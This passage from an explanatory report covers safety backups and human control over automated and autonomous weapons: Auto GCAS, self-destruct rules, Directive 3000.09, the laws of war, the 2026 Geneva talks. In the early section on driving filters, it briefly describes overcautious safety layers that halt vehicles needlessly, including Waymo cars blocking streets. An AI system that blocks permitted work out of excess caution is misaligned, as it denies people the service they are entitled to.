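This protection depends on what the backup can detect. Bansal and colleagues describe a laser-based detector that is guaranteed to find an obstacle only if it is tall enough for its distance. If detection is guaranteed at 40 metres, the same braking figures limit the car to about 78 kilometres an hour. The guarantee also holds only under the conditions engineers assumed for the sensors and the vehicle.

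The main drawback is excessive caution. In an earlier version of the design that Bansal and colleagues build on, the backup can only bring the car to a full stop, and it may do so even when the trained model was right. In their version, the safety layer first sends the model the limit its plan would break and requests a new one. It takes over only if the new plan is also unsafe.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) identifies another gap in most such filters, which check for nearby hazards such as collisions but not whether the vehicle can still finish its trip. Waymo's taxis had a similar problem in San Francisco, where cars that stopped as a precaution blocked streets.

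### A machine that acts because the pilot can't

Run-time assurance has saved lives in the F-16 fighter. Undamaged F-16s sometimes crash into the ground because their pilots are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Since late 2014, the US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, to prevent them.

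Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot does not have to act, but can override the system.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a tight turn. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. The instructor had recognized the danger and acted at once, but the unconscious student couldn't hear him. The plane's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled it up at about the time of the third call, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

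Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the ground collision avoidance system, which the company helped develop, with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. In December 2026, when the company announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, it said the system had saved "at least" 13 pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). For comparison, DefenceTalk reports 34 ground collision crashes and 24 deaths between 1992 and 2004.

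Counting the crashes the system prevented means judging what would have happened without it, which is fairly easy if the pilot was unconscious in a dive. The count is less useful for testing the claim in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98 percent of these deaths, because that would also require counting the crashes it failed to prevent.

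Automatic ground collision avoidance works partly because it does very little. Air Combat Command lists activating only when necessary to prevent a collision among the design requirements. A system that intervened earlier would leave more margin for error, but it would also interrupt deliberate low flying and give pilots a reason to switch it off. MCAS on the 737 MAX was also meant to make flying safer, but it intervened when the plane did not need it.

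### Harm: weapons with a limited life

Militaries can limit the total harm a faulty weapon does by giving it less ammunition, a smaller area or less time. Suppose a patrolling drone encounters two objects an hour that it would mistake for targets. In 24 hours it would encounter 48. A two-hour limit reduces that to four, and carrying only two missiles reduces the possible wrong attacks to two. These limits work without a better sensor or a working radio link, but the drone would also find and attack fewer real targets.

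Rules requiring weapons to disable themselves are much older than computers. A drifting naval mine can sink any ship it meets, long after the people who laid it have lost track of it. The Hague rules of 1907 banned drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control. Moored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes once they had missed. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles while it looks for radars, reportedly destroys itself if it finds none before its flight ends.

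Self-destruct mechanisms fail too, sometimes much more often than tests suggest. Israel's M85 bomblet had one, and its supporters said about one percent of the bomblets failed to explode. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, researchers working with Norwegian People's Aid examined where the bomblets had fallen and estimated the failure rate at about ten percent.

A second mechanism can help if it works differently from the first. Under a 1996 international protocol, no more than one in ten of certain remotely delivered landmines may fail to destroy itself within 30 days. The mines also need a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If the first mechanism fails on one in ten mines, the backup has to disable at least 99 percent of those. A disabled mine still contains explosive, so somebody has to clear it.

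### Time to corrective action: when stopping is dangerous

An automatic shutdown can cut the time to corrective action from minutes to a fraction of a second. It works well for an order router, which does no harm while switched off, but an aircraft in flight needs working controls until it lands. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction stops, which is why Three Mile Island still needed cooling water. If a ship's defences shut down for two minutes during an attack, a missile 80 seconds away will arrive before they restart.

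Designers of these systems have to choose a safe state for them to switch to, which may be a simpler mode of operation. Scharre sets out three options for an armed drone that loses contact with its operators. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that people have already approved. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may choose new targets. The fail-safe drone does the least damage if the software is faulty, but an enemy who can jam the radio may be able to destroy it without a fight. The fail-deadly drone gives the enemy less to gain from jamming, but nobody can stop a mistake once contact is lost.

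An enemy may also learn to trigger a shutdown. Even without an enemy, protective devices can spread a failure, as relays did in the 2003 blackout. Designers can reduce this risk by testing how protective devices interact and by making sure a false shutdown of one unit doesn't overload the next.

### Pairing human judgment with machine speed

Scharre argues that militaries can divide a task between a person and a machine, giving each the part it does better. His example is C-RAM, an American system that defends bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its radars track the incoming round, and its software marks a zone around each friendly aircraft that the weapon must not fire into. An operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button to authorise the shot.

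C-RAM's software tracks aircraft faster and more precisely than its human operator, but the operator may recognise a situation that nobody programmed for. Scharre argues that the operator can act like a circuit breaker in a market, provided that training and culture lead operators to make a real judgment. He gives no figures for how often they catch a mistake, so his argument rests mainly on the system's design.

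A case from the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo shows what human judgment can add. An American crew was guiding a weapon by camera towards a suspected Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. They steered the weapon into an empty field. Their headquarters had supplied the coordinates, so a machine that simply followed them would have hit the building.

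Those 12 seconds were enough for a crew who were already watching and had one simple alternative. Scharre, writing in 2016, also draws on chess, where teams of people and computers could then beat either alone. But when players had only 30 to 60 seconds per move, the person added nothing and could introduce errors. He expected that people would need more time per move to contribute as computers improved.

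## What do military policy and law require?

Engineers can give a weapon a short range, few missiles and a reliable off switch, but someone has to require these limits. In the United States, much of that requirement comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. One of its stated aims is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. The definition also includes civilian harm beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow.

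### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon.

The directive therefore does not require a human to approve every attack. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official claims that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." If that means the operator approves each attack, the directive does not support the claim, because it allows autonomous weapons under certain conditions.

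Several of those conditions deal with speed and scale. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, check for unexpected behaviour, and test again after changing the software. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request input from the operator. Operators need a display of the weapon's status and a clear way to switch its functions off.

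For weapons that need senior approval, developers must also show before deployment that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. This would help if hundreds of copies shared a fault. But fast updates can spread faults, as CrowdStrike's did, so retesting the weapon after an update matters as much as updating it quickly.

The directive gives no figures for these requirements. It defines a supervised weapon as one that operators can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This definition resembles Scharre's idea of damage potential, but it sets no limit on the damage or on the time an operator may need. The limits on time and area also depend on the commander's intent. A commander who intended a drone to hunt radars for 24 hours across thousands of miles could comply, although senior officials would first have to approve the drone.

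### Which weapons skip the senior review?

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, though not from the general testing requirements. The rules would probably apply to systems from earlier sections as follows:

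| System | Likely category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile fired at a radar the operator chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base | Supervised defence against missiles | No |
| Drone that hunts radars and asks before each attack | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone that hunts radars without asking | Autonomous | Yes |
| Maven | Software that is not itself a weapon | Directive does not apply |

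Militaries have decades of experience with weapons like Patriot and use them against missiles and other equipment, not people. That is a better reason to exempt them from review than short warning times, which explain why Patriot needs an automatic mode but not why it should skip a review that would take place long before any attack. But the exemption depends on what the weapon is supposed to hit, and in 2003 Patriot killed three allied airmen even though its intended targets were missiles.

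The directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed ships against enemy equipment. The exemption could cover the patrol drones in the earlier border example, which fired back only at other drones, if an operator could stop them in time. Senior officials might therefore never review the kind of weapon that could start a flash war.

### What the directive leaves open

The directive bans no particular type of weapon, and Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change." Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new text kept the ambiguous phrase about human judgment without clarifying it. Scharre's notes on the revision (CNAS, 2023) suggest that the Pentagon left the phrase alone because it had been central to the American position in international talks, so changing it would have been very significant.

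The directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to the police, as Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out. It also excludes cyber operations, where the flash war argument is relatively strong. It does not limit how many copies of an approved weapon a commander may use at once, and it does not specifically require tests of how the weapon would interact with an enemy's automated weapons.

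The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, though the Pentagon must now tell Congress about any waiver. Outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as itself a weapon system. This could bring software such as Maven under the directive's rules on testing and displays.

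### Can a few seconds of review satisfy the laws of war?

The laws of war apply to an attack regardless of what a military's own policy allows. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, sets out the three duties most relevant here. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic duties as customary law.

- **Distinction:** attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects.
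- **Proportionality:** do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precaution:** do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

None of these duties sets a minimum time for review. What is "feasible" depends on the circumstances, so a Patriot crew facing a missile may lawfully decide faster than officers planning to bomb a building. Haste is a poor excuse if the attacker chose the deadline. At Minab, staff had years to check the target.

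A few seconds can be enough if they come at the end of a longer check, or if the reviewer sees something new. The crew over Kosovo used their last 12 seconds well because the picture had just sharpened. But the officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was a man learned almost nothing about whether he was a fighter. If the rest of the process had not established that he was a fighter, it is hard to see how their review could have met the duty to verify.

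Proportionality is harder to judge in seconds, because someone has to estimate how many civilians are likely to be present and weigh them against the military gain. Officers can do much of this in advance, but the estimate becomes less reliable as people move. Suppose groups of civilians enter an area at random, one every ten hours on average. If a weapon searches the area for ten minutes after the commander last checks it, the chance that a new group arrives during the search is about 2 percent, compared with 55 percent if it searches for eight hours. A short time limit therefore makes it more likely that the commander's judgment is still valid when the weapon fires.

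The duty to call off an attack raises a similar problem, because nobody can recall a munition that is out of radio contact. Its users therefore have to do more of the checking before they launch it.

### The Political Declaration

In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states had endorsed by late 2024. Much of it resembles the directive. Under the declaration, states should test military AI throughout its life, give it well-defined uses, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

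The declaration is broader than the directive in ways that matter for targeting. It covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems, and calls on states to train people to guard against automation bias. But it is not legally binding and provides for no inspections or penalties. Neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

### The decision in Geneva

Early on November 21, 2026, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to work on an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. They will "elaborate" the instrument because some countries objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the work should establish which weapons states can forbid under humanitarian law and which they can only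 regulate.

It is still undecided whether the result will bind anyone. Most of the countries wanted a treaty, but the convention works by consensus, so any country could block one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, emphasises Russian objections on the final night.

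Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, and the United States prefers national policies and non-binding commitments. Both countries already have the technology, and The New Indian Express reports that they are reluctant to accept binding limits on it.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty and wanted to negotiate it within a year. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The group called the final mandate "watered-down".

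The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, also wants a treaty. In 2021 it called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users can't adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of their use. It also called for people to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene in time.

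The ICRC's limits on time and area resemble those in the American directive, but international law would impose them, and a commander could not choose looser ones. The limit on scale would address a gap in the directive. The proposal would also allow defences such as Phalanx, which shoot at missiles.

The supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as other states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. That would remove the need for consensus and allow stronger rules than the main military powers would accept, but the United States and Russia never joined the mine ban and would probably stay out of this treaty too.

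### The pull towards speed

While diplomats discussed limits, the Pentagon was trying to adopt AI faster. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum calling for an "AI-first" military. Hegseth later told senators that AI gave an advantage in many areas, including "targeting cycles", according to *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026).

 

On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes as the military's 12th combatant command. Under a November 30 memo, the command is to begin operating on October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's mission includes working with industry "to rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Creating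 the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

Directive 3000.09 already binds every combatant commander, so the lack of any mention of human judgment in the mission statement proves little by itself. The number of weapons is the larger concern. The directive provides for reviews of each type of weapon, while the command's job is to help field many copies, so any fault that a review misses will be present in more weapons.

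AI companies have also tried to set limits on military use through their contracts. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* reports that the Pentagon rejected safeguards Anthropic had proposed in 2026, designated the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. Contract terms offer limited protection if the military can switch to another supplier.

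### Does approval amount to control?

On September 16, 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments on automation bias and the calculations of review time both support this concern.

Testing the software alone won't show whether the people using it have control. *Testing the Limits* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that common tests of AI models reveal little about how people use them under time pressure in a military hierarchy, and do not adequately cover over-reliance. A better test would give officers realistic targets, some of them wrong, and measure how many of the wrong ones they catch at the pace of a real campaign.

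NOTUS reports that a Senate draft of the 2026 defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would give the directive's phrase legal force without defining it. The draft would also require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons. Those reports could provide some of the missing evidence about how well supervision works.

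### The European rule for civilian systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 describes human oversight in more detail, but excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. People overseeing a civilian system that the Act classes as high-risk must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, reject its output and stop it safely. High-risk uses include deciding who receives public benefits, dispatching emergency services and helping to run power grids safely.

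For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This could catch more mistakes, but only if the second person checks the match instead of just accepting the first person's answer.

The act would not have covered many of the failures described in earlier sections. It does not count a program as AI if the program only follows rules written by people, so it would exclude Knight's old order code and most of the relays in the 2003 blackout. Such programs can act as quickly as a trained model.

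### A person for every attack, or tested limits?

Some people want a human decision before each lethal attack. Vice President JD Vance has said that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines." *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes him and urges Congress to write the principle into law. Besides the moral argument, a practical reason for requiring this is that a person who decides each time can stop after the first mistake.

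Opponents reply that this is unworkable against fast threats. In the earlier example of ten missiles arriving at a ship in 80 seconds, an operator who needed 12 seconds to approve each shot could shoot at only six. A weapon that has passed realistic tests and can fire only at missiles, within a small area, may protect the crew and bystanders better than a hurried operator.

Tests can support only limited claims. To be 95 percent confident that a weapon makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000 decisions, testers need about 3,000 independent trials with no mistakes. Those trials must also resemble the war in which the military will use the weapon. Even many trials against the wrong mix of aircraft would not have revealed that Patriot's criteria were too broad for Iraq.

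Both sides make concessions. The advocacy group ARI accepts that there are serious arguments for military autonomy, including its speed. The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires human judgment and a way for operators to switch functions off. Horowitz expects the military to value reliable weapons, but he told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by protecting the human role in decisions to use force.

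Retired general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the steps leading to an attack and AI that controls them. Many people on both sides could probably accept that distinction, but it is hard to apply when officers approve almost everything the software proposes.

The two sides agree most about defences against missiles and least about attacks on people. A drone hunting vehicles under radio jamming is a harder case, because nobody can approve its targets once it loses contact. A military that required approval would have to give up such attacks, even if the enemy kept making them. If it allowed them within tested limits, it would be relying on the commander's judgment before launch that no civilian vehicles would enter the area.
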